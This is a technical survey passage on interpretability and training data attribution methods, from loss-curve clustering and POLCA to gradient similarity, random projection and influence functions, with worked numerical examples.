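The similarly named training Jacobian contains the derivatives of a network's final parameters with respect to its initial ones, so it describes a whole training run and has no separate value for each example. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, computed it for a digit classifier with 4,810 parameters. In about 3,000 directions, a small change to the initial parameters produced almost the same change in the final ones. Changing the final parameters along these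 directions hardly affected predictions on ordinary test images, though it did affect predictions on white noise. Shuffling the labels left the directions largely the same, but replacing the training images with noise left almost none of them.

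## Grouping examples by their loss during training

The per-example loss is the easiest signal to collect, because training already computes it and it is only one number per example. On its own, that number gives little information about how the network handles the example. In the digit classifier, a loss of 0.69 means that the network gave the correct digit a probability of 0.5. A smudged 7 and a 4 that resembles a 9 can both have this loss.

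Ties in loss are especially common once a network is well trained. Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of several language models on about 10 million tokens and found that values near zero were by far the most common. The final loss cannot distinguish the tokens in that large group from one another.

### From one loss to a loss curve

Recording the loss at many checkpoints gives each example a loss curve. *Loss Knows Best* (2026), a paper on detecting wrong labels, points out that two video frames can end training with similar losses even if their curves were very different. The network may have learned one frame in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and the other much later.

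When the parameters move by Δθ between two checkpoints, the loss on an example with gradient g changes by roughly g·Δθ, as it does over a single training step. Each segment of the curve therefore measures how far the example's gradient points along the direction in which the parameters moved. A curve over 100 checkpoints contains 99 of these measurements, far fewer than the number of entries in the digit classifier's gradient at a single checkpoint.

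If two examples have the same gradient throughout training, their losses rise and fall together, but examples whose losses rise and fall together can have very different gradients. Suppose a network has two parameters, the gradients of two examples are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and training moves the parameters by (−0.1, 0). The cosine between the gradients is −0.8, yet both losses fall by 0.1, because the gradients differ only in the second component and training did not change the second parameter.

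*SmallToLarge (S2L)* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) proves that examples with similar loss curves have similar gradients under certain assumptions. The theorem holds even when the curves come from a small model and the gradients from a larger one. It assumes that two examples' curves on the small model differ by at most ε, and that each curve is within δ of the same example's curve on the large model. It also assumes that the curvature of each loss is at most C and the length of the parameter vector is at most D. The bound on the difference between the gradients is a fraction with the numerator 2(ε + 2δ) + 2CD². The 2CD² term remains even if all the curves are identical, so the theorem permits examples with the same curve to have quite different gradients.

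### Ranking examples by difficulty

Earlier work reduced each example's training history to one or two scores and used these to rank examples by difficulty. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counted forgetting events, which occur when the network misclassifies an example that it classified correctly the previous time the example came up in training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 31% of the training images had no forgetting events in any of five runs. The counts were fairly stable across random seeds, with an average correlation of 0.89 between runs. When the researchers randomly changed the labels of 20% of the images, those images were among the most forgotten.

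*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) records the probability that a language model gives to the correct label after each epoch, then plots each example by the mean and standard deviation of these probabilities. Examples with a high mean and a small spread are easy for the model, those with a low mean and a small spread are hard, and those with a large spread are ambiguous. Many of the hard examples had wrong labels. On WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank puzzles that require common sense, a model trained on only the most ambiguous third of the examples scored 87.6% on a separately built test, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on everything. Selecting a third by forgetting events gave 84.8%, slightly worse than selecting a third at random.

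Variance of gradients (VoG) uses the input Jacobian instead of the loss. In *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker take the derivative of the score for an image's class with respect to each pixel at several checkpoints. They compute how much each pixel's derivative varies between checkpoints, average over the pixels, and compare the result with other images of the same class. Late in training, images with high scores tended to have cluttered backgrounds or unusual camera angles, and the network misclassified them more often. In the first three epochs, high-scoring images instead had lower error rates. The researchers attribute this to early updates depending mostly on easy examples and late ones on difficult examples. Interpreting a VoG score therefore requires knowing which checkpoints it came from.

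All three methods can help find labels to check or choose training examples. But they do not show that the network uses the same mechanism for two examples, because two examples can be equally difficult for unrelated reasons. The most frequently forgotten images in CIFAR-10 included both mislabelled images and images with uncommon features. *Loss Knows Best* describes the same ambiguity in video, where correctly labelled frames that are visually difficult can keep a high loss through much of training, just as mislabelled frames do.

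The scores also do not depend on the order of the epochs. If the probability a network gives the correct label over four epochs is 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 for one example, and 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for another, both examples have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. They appear at the same point on a cartography map, although the network learned the first and forgot the second.

### Clustering whole curves

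Keeping the whole curve preserves the timing. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, tested whether loss curves can recover known skills, using a synthetic reasoning task called LEGO. Each example consists of five shuffled statements that define variables in terms of one another, followed by a question about one of them. For instance:

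b = not y, r = 1, m = b, q = m, y = not r. What is b?

The chain begins at r, which is 1, so y is 0 and b is 1. Since b is the third variable in the chain, the example belongs to skill 3. A question about r would belong to skill 1 and one about q to skill 5.

The researchers trained a model ten times, each time with a different random mixture of the five skills, and measured the loss on 500 validation examples at 120 checkpoints per run. This gave each example a list of 1,200 losses. They sorted the lists into five groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. The groups matched the true skills with 61.0% accuracy. Clustering the trained model's embeddings (activations used as a summary of a text) reached only 38.4%. Embeddings from the model before this training and from a separate sentence-embedding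 model reached 24 to 25%, little better than guessing among five groups.

The changing mixtures probably matter a great deal. If one run contains many examples of skill 3 and few of skill 4, and another run reverses the proportions, the two skills will have different curves even if the model learns them at a similar pace under an even mixture. So the method tests one form of behavioural similarity, which is how examples respond to changes in the training data. It requires ten training runs, and it still put 39% of the examples in the wrong group in a task with only five skills.

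The skills came from the design of the task and may not match the model's mechanisms. Chen and colleagues found that adding skill 3 to the training data made roughly no difference to the loss on skill 4, even though computing the fourth variable requires the third. Adding skill 2 did lower the loss on skill 4.

Yang and colleagues applied curve clustering to natural data, a collection of 262,040 maths problems. They recorded the losses while fine-tuning Pythia-70M, a small language model, and sorted the problems into 100 clusters. A single topic dominated most clusters, more so than in clusters based on the embeddings of Phi-2, a much larger model fine-tuned on the same problems. A model with 410 million parameters did better when trained on 30,000 problems sampled evenly from the clusters than when trained on the whole collection for the same number of steps.

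This is good evidence that the clusters capture some of the variety in the data, but weaker evidence about mechanisms. One cluster the researchers describe contains multiple-choice questions that need several steps of reasoning, and the answer format may be what these questions have in common. The researchers also cluster each source of problems separately, which would make the clusters purer wherever a source covers only a few topics.

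Nagaraj, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Muses*, compare loss curves in pairs by correlating the changes in two examples' losses from one epoch to the next. They keep the training images whose losses move most closely with those of a validation set. A network trained on a tenth of CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, selected this way reached 35.5% accuracy, about one percentage point better than the next best selection method. They interpret a negative correlation as a conflict in which learning one example harms the other. That may be true of some pairs, but a correlation cannot establish it, since training on other examples may have moved both losses. Cutting the learning rate can also affect many curves at once and make unrelated examples look alike.

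Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested whether tasks with similar internal activations also have similar learning curves. They used 91 simple tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form, writing a word in capitals, or doing both. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activations over prompts it had answered correctly. They then predicted a combined task's accuracy curve during training from the curves of tasks with similar activations. The squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves averaged between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model.

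Some of that agreement would be expected anyway, because accuracy curves mostly rise. Still, the result makes it more plausible that learning curves carry information about a model's internals. Clustering relies on the reverse inference, from similar curves to similar internals, which fails whenever a model happens to learn two unrelated tasks at the same time.

### Examples that need more than one skill

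Michaud and colleagues proposed that networks learn knowledge in discrete pieces, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a given piece or lacks it. They built an artificial dataset in which this is true. It contains 500 subtasks, and each input combines a marker for one of them with 100 random bits. The correct answer depends on whether three of those bits, different for each subtask, add up to an odd or an even number. During training, the loss on each subtask stays flat for a while and then drops. The drops come at different times, so the average loss falls smoothly.

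For real text, the researchers followed the loss on individual tokens across language models of increasing size, rather than across the checkpoints of one model. On some tokens the loss dropped once, at a particular size. They call these tokens monogenic, by analogy with traits that depend on a single gene. On most tokens the loss fell at several sizes. If the hypothesis is right, these tokens are polygenic, meaning that several skills contribute to the prediction.

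The classification is tentative. Each model size was trained only once, so the researchers acknowledge that a sharp drop in loss could be noise, and that a gradual curve may reflect gradual learning rather than a series of discrete skills.

Polygenic tokens, which require more than one skill to predict, don't fit methods that put each example in exactly one cluster. Suppose a model learns skill P at step 1,000 and skill Q at step 5,000. Predicting token A requires only P, predicting token B requires only Q, and predicting token C requires both. The loss on C drops twice, once alongside A's loss and once alongside B's. Putting C with A hides what it has in common with B, and giving C its own cluster hides both connections. The problem grows quickly with the number of skills, since ten skills allow 1,023 combinations. Michaud and colleagues had the same problem when they clustered gradients,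 and called the assumption of one skill per token "likely unrealistic".

### Splitting a loss curve by direction

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) deals with this by splitting each example's loss curve into several, one for each of a set of directions in parameter space. The method is called Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA). If the model learns P when its parameters move in one direction and Q when they move in another, token C can be clustered with A along the first direction and with B along the second.

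The researchers first choose the directions from eigenvectors of the Hessian, whose eigenvalues measure the curvature of the loss along them. At each of a series of checkpoints, they take the Hessian of the loss over a sample of training data, remove the directions they have already collected, and add the direction with the largest remaining eigenvalue. The directions are therefore all perpendicular.

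For a model with 9.5 million parameters, the full Hessian would have about 90 trillion entries, so the researchers compute only its products with chosen vectors. Training tends to bounce back and forth along directions of high curvature without making progress, so they later discard any direction along which the average loss increased over the whole run.

The second step divides up the change in loss. If b is one of the directions and has length 1, then b·Δθ is how far the parameters moved along it and b·g is the slope of the example's loss along it. Multiplying the two gives that direction's contribution, and adding the contributions gives

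Δℓ ≈ Σ (b·g)(b·Δθ), summed over directions

Suppose the slopes along two directions are 2 and 1, and the parameters move by −0.1 and 0.2. The contributions are −0.2 and 0.2. The total is zero and the ordinary loss curve stays flat, although the example has benefited from the first movement and suffered from the second. (The sum also leaves out any movement outside the chosen directions.)

The third step adds the second-order term, which for each direction is ½λₓ(b·Δθ)², where λₓ is the curvature of that example's loss along b. Calculating λₓ separately for every example would be expensive, so the researchers estimate it from the curvature λ of the average loss:

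λₓ ≈ λ × (b·Δgₓ) / (b·Δg)

Here Δgₓ is the change in the example's gradient between checkpoints and Δg is the change in the average gradient. If the average loss has a curvature of 4, and the example's slope along b changes half as much as the average slope, the estimate is 2. The formula assumes that b is an eigenvector of both the example's Hessian and the average Hessian. The researchers concede that this is unlikely, but the correction made little difference in their experiments.

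Finally, they add up each direction's contributions from the start of training to get a projected loss curve for every token. For each direction, they drop the tokens whose projected loss rises and cluster the rest with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN does not require the number of clusters in advance and can leave outliers ungrouped.

### Finding the carry in three-digit addition

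The researchers first tried POLCA on a small transformer they had trained to add two three-digit numbers. They examined the four output digits of 1,250 sums, or 5,000 tokens. To predict a digit, the model has to account for the digit's position in the answer and whether a 1 is carried from the column to its right. In 348 + 275 = 0623, the tens digit and the hundreds digit both receive a carry.

Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions, which the model learned at noticeably different times. It did not isolate the tokens that involved a carry, which made up only 51% of the best cluster. This is close to chance, since 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits receive a carry if the digits are random.

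POLCA recovered both skills. One cluster along the first direction consisted almost entirely of thousands digits. Carries were involved in 90% of the tokens in one cluster along the second direction, and the highest share in any cluster along any direction was 97%.

The researchers also looked for hidden breakthroughs, which are sudden changes in a cluster's curves after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. They compared POLCA with several alternatives, including Loss Change Allocation, an earlier method that assigns changes in loss to individual parameters:

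| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss Change Allocation | 79% | 2% |
| Random perpendicular directions | 90% | 3% |
| Hessian directions, no curvature correction | 95% | 31% |
| Hessian directions, full POLCA | 97% | 36% |

The second column somewhat overstates POLCA's advantage, because it gives the best result over many directions, each with its own clusters, whereas the ordinary loss has only one set of clusters and so fewer chances to succeed. Random directions also get many chances, and they reached 90%. Most of the improvement in finding carries therefore seems to come from splitting the loss at all, and only a little from using the Hessian. The Hessian made a much larger difference to finding changes late in training.

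The result also depended on knowing what to look for. The researchers used the correct carry labels to identify the successful clusters, and they chose the clustering settings and type of direction that worked best on the addition task. Someone studying an unfamiliar dataset would not have known labels to guide these choices.

### English text

The second test used a transformer with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. The researchers clustered 12,600 tokens along each of 30 directions. They discarded 4 directions because the average loss increased along them. A program then tagged the part of speech of each token and of the three words or symbols before it, and looked for short descriptions that fitted at least 70% of a cluster. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple description.

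One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Two other clusters contained phrases that looked similar but had different roles. One had appositive noun phrases, such as "the capital of France" in "Paris, the capital of France, is large", and the other had phrases such as items in a list. Moving the parameters along another direction lowered the loss on one of these two clusters and raised it on the other. Clustering the ordinary loss curves found only one fairly simple skill, continuing a noun of several tokens.

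The English results are harder to assess than the arithmetic ones because nobody knows the correct groups. The researchers refined the automatic descriptions by hand after reading the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster, so the labels may fit those examples better than the rest. POLCA uses loss gradients, so it may have grouped the tokens in the "to" and "from" cluster because they share answers rather than a mechanism.

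### Skills learned at the same time

Ordinary loss curves cannot separate two unrelated skills that the model learns over the same period. POLCA can separate them if they depend on different directions, but if both improve along the same direction, their examples still merge into one cluster.

Training the model again may not separate two skills that it learned at the same time, because skills tend to appear in a similar order each time. Liu and colleagues recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task, and compared the order across 45 pairs of models, some trained on quite different data. The average rank correlation was 0.81, though it fell substantially when they defined success relative to each model's own best accuracy. Changing the mixture of training examples, as Chen and colleagues did, seems a better way to separate the skills.

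Widely spaced checkpoints make the problem worse, because skills learned between the same two checkpoints appear to be learned at the same time. Liu and colleagues had about 20 checkpoints for the first trillion tokens of each model's training. Kangaslahti and colleagues saved checkpoints far more often, which was practical because their models were tiny by current standards. They expect a weaker signal in larger models, where saving that many checkpoints is impractical.

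It is also unsettled which directions to use. A single Hessian eigenvector may mix several concepts, in which case unrelated examples can improve along it together. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that non-perpendicular directions might match individual concepts better. But the contributions of such directions would no longer simply add up to the change in loss, because movement along one would also count partly as movement along another.

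POLCA also lacks much of the loss's appeal because it needs a gradient for every token at every checkpoint, as well as the Hessian calculations. The researchers think that directions that take less computation to find could replace the Hessian ones with little effect on the quality of the clusters. The result for random directions supports this as far as carrying is concerned, but any choice of direction still requires the gradients.

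## Computing and comparing gradients in a large model

In a model with billions of parameters, full gradients are too large to store for every example. Researchers therefore compute part of the gradient, compress it and rescale it before comparing examples, and each step can change which examples look similar.

Two systems illustrate most of the choices. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) scores about 270,000 instruction-following examples by how much each would help a model with a chosen task. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, which searches all 365 million passages of a model's training text for those that most affected a given answer.

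### Which loss to differentiate

A language model has a loss for every token, so "the gradient of an example" could refer to one token, an answer or a whole document. For a query such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA", Chang and colleagues differentiate only the loss on "USA". Including the prompt would add the gradients of the loss on its words. Unexpected words contribute most, so the result might mainly reflect the college's unusual name.

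Training passages have no marked answer, so Chang and colleagues add up the gradients of all tokens in the passage. This tends to favour long, repetitive passages. For example, the model wrongly gave English as the language of the word "Présent", and one of the highest-scoring passages for this answer was a web page repeating that an entry was available only in English and other languages. The researchers suspect that many weakly relevant statements add up to a large score.

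Averaging over tokens has the opposite bias. If the token gradients are equally long and perpendicular to one another, the length of their sum over n tokens grows as √n, and the length of their average shrinks as 1/√n. A 400-token answer then has a summed gradient ten times longer than that of a 4-token answer, and an averaged gradient ten times shorter. Xia and colleagues found that averaging heavily favoured short answers and made the resulting model worse. Scoring each token separately would avoid both biases, but they rejected it because computing a gradient for every token would take too much compute.

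The loss on a correct answer also reflects everything else the answer involves. Someone who wants to know which training sentences taught a model that "The boy hurt himself" is grammatical will also retrieve sentences about boys and injuries. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, deal with this by using minimal pairs, such as that sentence and "The boy hurt herself". They take the margin m, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and differentiate

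−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

The words before the two sentences differ have the same probabilities in both, so they cancel in the margin m. The gradient of the loss is the gradient of m multiplied by −σ(−m). This factor has a size of 0.5 when the model has no preference and 0.007 when the margin is 5, so pairs that the model already gets right with confidence add little to the gradient. The loss is therefore better suited to finding sentences that would strengthen a weak preference than to finding those that produced a strong one.

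Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use the same kind of pair, but they score each training sentence against both members and subtract the score for the incorrect one from the score for the correct one.

A small test may not reveal a poor choice of loss. TRAK, an earlier scoring method, differentiates a margin between the correct output and the alternatives. Chang and colleagues tested how highly it ranked sentences that state a given fact, using the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first such sentence. TRAK scored 0.401 when each query had only 300 distractors, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues attribute the failure largely to the margin, to a correction that TRAK applies per example instead of per token, and to the lack of normalisation.

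### Which parameters to include

Chang and colleagues use all of the model's parameters except the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. Many researchers save computation by using only the last layer. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) object in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* that last-layer gradients can cancel.

Suppose half of the training examples push a bias up by 1 and the other half push it down by 1. The bias never moves, so it plays no part in what the network learns. Its gradient still adds 1 or −1 to the dot product of every pair of examples' gradients, which can outweigh smaller but more informative contributions.

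Yeh and colleagues found this pattern in a small news classifier. Its 102 biases had a slightly larger total gradient than its 21,120 other weights (both counts exclude the token embeddings), but moved about a sixth as far during training. Cancellation was also worse in later layers. The average cosine between two examples' gradients rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last, which suggests the last layer does similar things for most examples. They also removed the training examples that most supported a prediction and retrained the model. The prediction for the correct class fell by 0.077 when they used first-layer gradients to choose the examples, and by 0.016 when they used last-layer gradients.

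They recommend comparing the gradients of the word embeddings. These gradients pass back through all the later layers, so they reflect context as well as the word itself. But a text gives a gradient only to the embeddings of words it contains, so two texts with no words in common can have similar gradients only through shared special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text. This is a serious drawback when looking for a common mechanism behind differently worded examples.

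Cancellation has proved an unreliable guide to the best layer. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) added wrong labels to eight language-understanding datasets, scored the training examples with gradients from different layers of four models, removed the lowest-scoring 30% and retrained, repeating each setup with ten random seeds. The amount of cancellation in a layer had little or no correlation with accuracy after retraining. Early and middle attention layers often did best, although the best layers of RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model, came later. On Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layer beat removing examples at random.

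Vitel and Chhabra agreed that the final classification layer was usually a poor choice, but part of the problem was how they combined the scores. A few very large values can dominate an average over many test examples. When each test example instead voted for the training examples with the lowest influence on it, the final layer of Mistral 7B rose from twelfth place to first with one scoring method. Scores from early, middle and late layers correlated only weakly, so a result from a single layer may not hold for the whole network.

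Another way to reduce the number of parameters is to use low-rank adapters (LoRA). Xia and colleagues freeze the original weights, add small trainable matrices to the network's linear layers, and differentiate only with respect to those matrices. For Llama-2-7B, this reduces the gradient to less than 2% of its full size. The resulting similarities describe how examples would change the adapters, so two examples that would change the frozen weights in different ways may look the same.

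### One checkpoint or many

A gradient from the final checkpoint may reveal little about examples that the network learned much earlier in training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracking Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method, now known as TracIn, that adds up an example's effects over the whole training run.

In its ideal form, TracIn adds up how much the loss on x′ falls each time training uses x. If training uses one example at a time, the sums for all training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on x′. Each fall is approximately the learning rate times the dot product of the loss gradients for x and x′. On handwritten digits, this approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss.

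Storing the parameters at every step is impractical, so the usual version takes the sum over saved checkpoints:

TracIn(x, x′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ gᵢ·g′ᵢ

Here gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the gradients at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the learning rate at that stage. The formula treats training as though it used each example once between checkpoints, with the parameters of the next checkpoint. Wang and colleagues' method avoids this approximation by computing the dot products during training.

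Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the whole-run scores better than the last checkpoint, because gradients become small once the loss flattens out. Different checkpoints also contain different information. Garima and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by each image's TracIn score with itself, which tends to be high for mislabelled images. Mislabelled deer and frogs stood out at epoch 30, and mislabelled trucks at epoch 150. When several checkpoints were combined, the top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions restricted to the last layer.

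LESS also works better with more than one checkpoint. Xia and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the 5% of examples with the highest scores and averaged its results on three benchmarks. The average was 46.0 with random selection, 47.8 with one checkpoint and 49.3 with four. The checkpoints came from a short warm-up run on a random 5% of the data. Using gradients from the original model instead gave 46.2, barely better than random selection.

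These results concern which examples help training. There is less reason to include early checkpoints when studying how the finished network handles two examples, because it may no longer use the mechanisms it used earlier in training. The final checkpoint is the natural choice, provided the gradients there are still large enough to be informative.

### Compressing the gradients

TrackStar's largest model has 8 billion parameters. Storing its full gradients for 365 million passages, at four bytes per number, would take about 12 million terabytes. Random projection shrinks each gradient g by multiplying it by a matrix P of random numbers, which has one row for each entry in the shorter vector Pg. Each entry of Pg is a random weighted sum of all the entries of g.

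With suitable scaling, the dot product of two projected gradients equals the original dot product on average. For two nearly perpendicular gradients of length 1, the typical error is about 1/√m, where m is the number of rows. This is 0.011 for the 8,192 rows used in LESS and 0.004 for the 65,536 used in TrackStar. The error does not depend on how many parameters the model has. The commonly cited Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that projection preserves the distances between n vectors to within a fraction ε if m is proportional to log(n)/ε².

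A cosine of 0.8 is therefore still easy to detect after projection, while one of 0.01 can be lost in the noise. Noise is a bigger problem in large datasets because more comparisons make a large error more likely. With 65,536 rows, the highest projected cosine among 365 million unrelated passages would be roughly 0.025, even if its true value were zero. The average cosine between ordinary examples can be of similar size. Yeh and colleagues, for example, measured an average of 0.035 in a first layer.

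Projection also hides which parameters produced a similarity. To find out whether it comes from early or late layers, researchers have to project each group of layers separately.

The number of rows needed depends on the task. Xia and colleagues did better than random selection with as few as 1,024 rows, though more rows gave better results. For Chang and colleagues' largest model, results were still improving at 65,536 rows, and they stopped there only because of memory limits. They think individual facts about a great many people and places are hard to compress.

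### Dot product or cosine

The dot product depends on length, so an irrelevant passage with a long gradient can outrank a relevant one. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. A relevant passage whose gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with the query's gradient scores 0.5. An irrelevant passage whose gradient has length 50 and a cosine of 0.02 scores 1.

Chang and colleagues measured how much this matters in a search of all 365 million passages. Besides computing the MRR, they took one extra training step separately on each of the ten highest-scoring passages for a query and recorded the average change in the probability of the correct answer.

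| Score | MRR | Change in probability of the correct answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.003 | +0.04 |
| Cosine | 0.252 | +1.95 |
| TrackStar (cosine with a curvature correction) | 0.338 | +2.11 |

The dot product often retrieved long, irrelevant passages. The researchers note that its poor result in the last column is surprising, because a passage with a large gradient should change the model a lot. They conclude that normalising removes noise.

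Xia and colleagues chose the cosine to counter the opposite bias, towards short answers. In Vitel and Chhabra's experiments, the cosine ranked above TracIn's dot product on Qwen-2.5 1.5B but slightly below it on Mistral 7B. Length may have mattered less in these experiments because many of the inputs were single sentences or pairs of sentences.

Relative influence gives a reason for dividing by the length of the training gradient. It is highest for the training example that would change the loss on the query most for a given amount of change in the loss overall, rather than the one that would simply change it most, so an example that affects the loss on everything has no advantage.

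Normalising can mislead when the network already classifies an example almost perfectly. Suppose the digit classifier gives two images of a 4 a probability of 0.999 for the correct digit, and gives the remaining 0.001 to 9 for one image and to 1 for the other. The output errors have a cosine of only 0.5, so the output-layer gradients would look quite different even if the two images had identical activations. That difference comes entirely from where the network puts the last 0.001 of probability. The dot product of the errors is 0.000001, which correctly indicates that the network has little left to learn from either image.

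Numerical errors also matter more when the gradient is small. An error of 0.001 in the second entry of the gradient (1, 0) hardly changes its direction, but the same error turns (0.001, 0) by 45 degrees. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so a probability of 0.999 rounds to 1 and the computed error on the correct class becomes 0.

Chang and colleagues suspect that small gradients caused some of TrackStar's failures. TrackStar retrieved fewer passages stating a fact when the fact appeared in at least 10,000 training passages than when it was moderately common. The model probably learned these very common facts early, leaving only small gradients at the final checkpoint. For the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top result described a recording by an Amsterdam orchestra. It is therefore worth recording each gradient's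 length as well as its direction, and treating the shortest gradients with suspicion.

### Correcting for curvature

A dot product weights all parameters equally, although training can move some much more easily than others. Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, account for this difference when estimating how the loss on one example would change if another example had less weight in training.

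Let L(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, and suppose that training has reached its minimum, where the gradient of L is zero. Reducing the weight of example x by ε changes the objective to L(θ) − εℓ(θ), where ℓ is the loss on x. At the new minimum,

∇L(θ) − ε∇ℓ(θ) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H(dθ/dε) − g = 0, where H is the Hessian of the average loss and g is the gradient on x. The minimum therefore moves at the rate H⁻¹g. Removing x altogether corresponds to ε = 1/N, so the loss on x′ changes by approximately

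Δℓ′ ≈ (1/N) g′ᵀH⁻¹g

If the result is positive, removing x would raise the loss on x′, which means that x was helping.

The inverse Hessian shrinks the contribution of directions with high curvature. Suppose two parameters have curvatures of 100 and 1, and the gradients of two examples are g = (1, 1) and g′ = (1, −0.5). The dot product is 0.5, so training on one example appears to lower the loss on the other. With the inverse Hessian included, the sum is 1/100 − 0.5 = −0.49, so training on one appears to raise the loss on the other. Moving the first parameter would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the training data, so removing x would mainly move the second.

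The full Hessian of a large model is too big to store or invert. Most large-scale methods start from the Gauss–Newton matrix, which combines the parameter Jacobians with the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. This matrix leaves out the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and for the usual losses it has no negative eigenvalues.

A linear layer's gradient is an outer product of activations and backpropagated errors. **K-FAC** (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses this structure to approximate the layer's curvature with two smaller matrices, one for how the activations vary together and one for how the errors do, treating activations and errors as if they varied independently. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each of these matrices has a million entries, compared with a trillion for the full curvature matrix.

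**EK-FAC** keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which takes another pass over the training data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied it to large language models. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the extra step did not clearly improve their results, so they used K-FAC.

**TrackStar** first divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size during training, which the optimiser has already estimated. It then projects the gradient, corrects it with a matrix of how the projected entries vary together, and scales it to length 1. The correction matrix is computed from both training examples and queries, to reduce the weight of whatever the queries have in common, such as the question template.

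**LESS** replaces each training gradient with the update that Adam would make, including Adam's running averages from the warm-up run. It compares this update with the plain gradient of the target examples, using the cosine, and adds up the results over four checkpoints. (Which examples this actually selects is a separate matter, since the form of the answers plays a large part.)

Dai and colleagues combine EK-FAC with relative influence. If B is the approximate inverse curvature and q is the gradient of their margin loss, the score of a training sentence with gradient g is

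qᵀBg / √(gᵀBg)

The denominator measures the length of the training gradient after the curvature correction, so a sentence cannot score highly just because its gradient is large.

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, correcting for curvature helped less than normalising the gradients' length. In a search of 19.6 million sentences, plain dot products gave a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.064, and cosine similarity gave 0.266. Adding the optimiser's estimates, the correction matrix or both raised the MRR only to between 0.290 and 0.300. Mixing the queries into the matrix raised it further, to 0.365.

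*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares raw, normalised, Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients on seven fine-tuned language models. The gradient methods tended to arrange the documents in similar ways overall but agreed only moderately on which documents mattered for a particular output. Normalising or adjusting the gradients may therefore change a list of nearest neighbours even when the overall arrangement stays similar.

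### Projection and curvature together

*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma does not cover scores that use the inverse of the curvature matrix. Projection changes the matrix to be inverted, and inversion magnifies small errors in directions with little curvature.

They prove that, without further adjustment, the projection can guarantee relative accuracy only if it has at least as many rows as the curvature matrix has non-zero eigenvalues. In large networks, this minimum is typically about the number of training examples.

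The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue before the inversion. The number of rows then needs to grow only with the effective dimension, the sum of μ/(μ + λ) over all eigenvalues μ. Suppose ten eigenvalues equal 100, a thousand equal 0.001, and λ is 0.1. The ten large eigenvalues add about 10 to the sum and the thousand small ones add about another 10, so the effective dimension is about 20, compared with 1,010 without damping.

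A new test example can cause an additional error. Part of its gradient may lie in directions where the training data produce no curvature. That part doesn't affect the true score for any training example, but it can change the score computed after projection. Hu and colleagues show that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

### Why the theory fits deep networks poorly

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training reached a unique minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Deep networks violate both assumptions. Researchers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero, and many solutions are equally good. Rescaling a hidden unit's weights, for example, can leave every prediction unchanged, so at any minimum the loss has zero curvature in that direction and the Hessian has no inverse.

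Damping makes the matrix invertible but changes what the formula estimates. Adding λ to the curvature is equivalent to penalizing movement away from the trained parameters θ* by (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖², and retraining without an example involves no such penalty.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The estimates also depended strongly on the regularisation, the method of approximating the inverse Hessian, and the choice of test examples. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) calls the cause of this fragility still unclear and re-examines the procedures people use to validate the estimates.

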